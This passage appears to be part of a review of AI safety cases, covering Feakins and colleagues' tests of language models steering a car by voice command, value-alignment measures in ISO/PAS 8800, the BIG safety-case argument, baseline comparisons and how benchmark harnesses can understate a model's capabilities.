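Feakins and colleagues conclude that most of the models are too slow for safe steering, and that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their evidence supports the first conclusion well for this set-up. The second goes further than the evidence, which comes from testing Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a related model so slow that they abandoned its test. Smaller or more efficient models might respond sooner, and Feakins and colleagues suggest evaluating them with the same argument.

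For value alignment, ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five measures: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, reward modelling and robustness testing. A buyer can specify values by writing instructions for the model, but Feakins and colleagues consider this untested in safety-critical use. Reward modelling, which trains a model on judgments of its answers, requires large resources and is usually controlled by the supplier.

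The models' scripts matched those chosen by a simple keyword rule for between 57% and 70% of the commands. These percentages are not accuracy rates, because the rule makes mistakes. For example, the rule and all four models responded to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. With 30 commands, the gap between 17 and 21 matches could easily be chance. The speaker repeated the commands live for each model, so the models did not receive identical transcripts.

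Some individual errors are more informative because they show models acting on input that gave them no adequate basis for a decision. Whisper once reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you", and the model that received this transcript still issued a command to stop. Whisper turned another request into Welsh, and the model again selected a script. These actions happened to be reasonable, so an ordinary score would count them as successes.

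Feakins and colleagues mark their argument as incomplete because the models repeatedly selected the wrong scripts, nobody knows how a suitable safety monitor would work, and the delays are too long. They present the experiment as proof that such failures can occur and don't estimate how often they do. Even 30 commands without a refusal would only support the claim that the refusal rate is below about 10%. The keyword rule handled the stop command correctly, so a developer could have ordinary software handle a few emergency commands before they reach the language model. That would remove this failure but not the delay in steering.

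### Benchmark evidence in safety cases for general-purpose models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate arguments for purpose-specific and general-purpose models. The purpose-specific argument covers the safety requirements, data and tests for one task. The general-purpose argument covers the model's capabilities and safeguards, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. When a purpose-specific model builds on a general one, the safety case can link the two arguments. For example, if a car maker used a general model to build a voice-command system, the supplier's benchmark results would support claims about the general model, but the car maker would still need its own tests of voice commands.

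Many tasks given to general-purpose models have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues describe safety cases based instead on the claim that the system is no worse than an existing one. This claim is convincing only if someone has measured the existing system, and Lee and colleagues note that many such baselines were never formally certified. In an example from Habli and colleagues, a satellite system for detecting wildfires must raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month. A car maker could set a similar limit for voice control by measuring how often drivers make errors with the existing buttons.

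Developers of the most capable models often use benchmarks in safety cases to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, so a low score counts in favour of safety. That claim has to hold for every harness an attacker might build, whereas choosing a technology for a car requires evidence that the model can do something, for which one successful harness is enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and well above that with a different harness the same day, so the standard result alone would have understated what the model could do.
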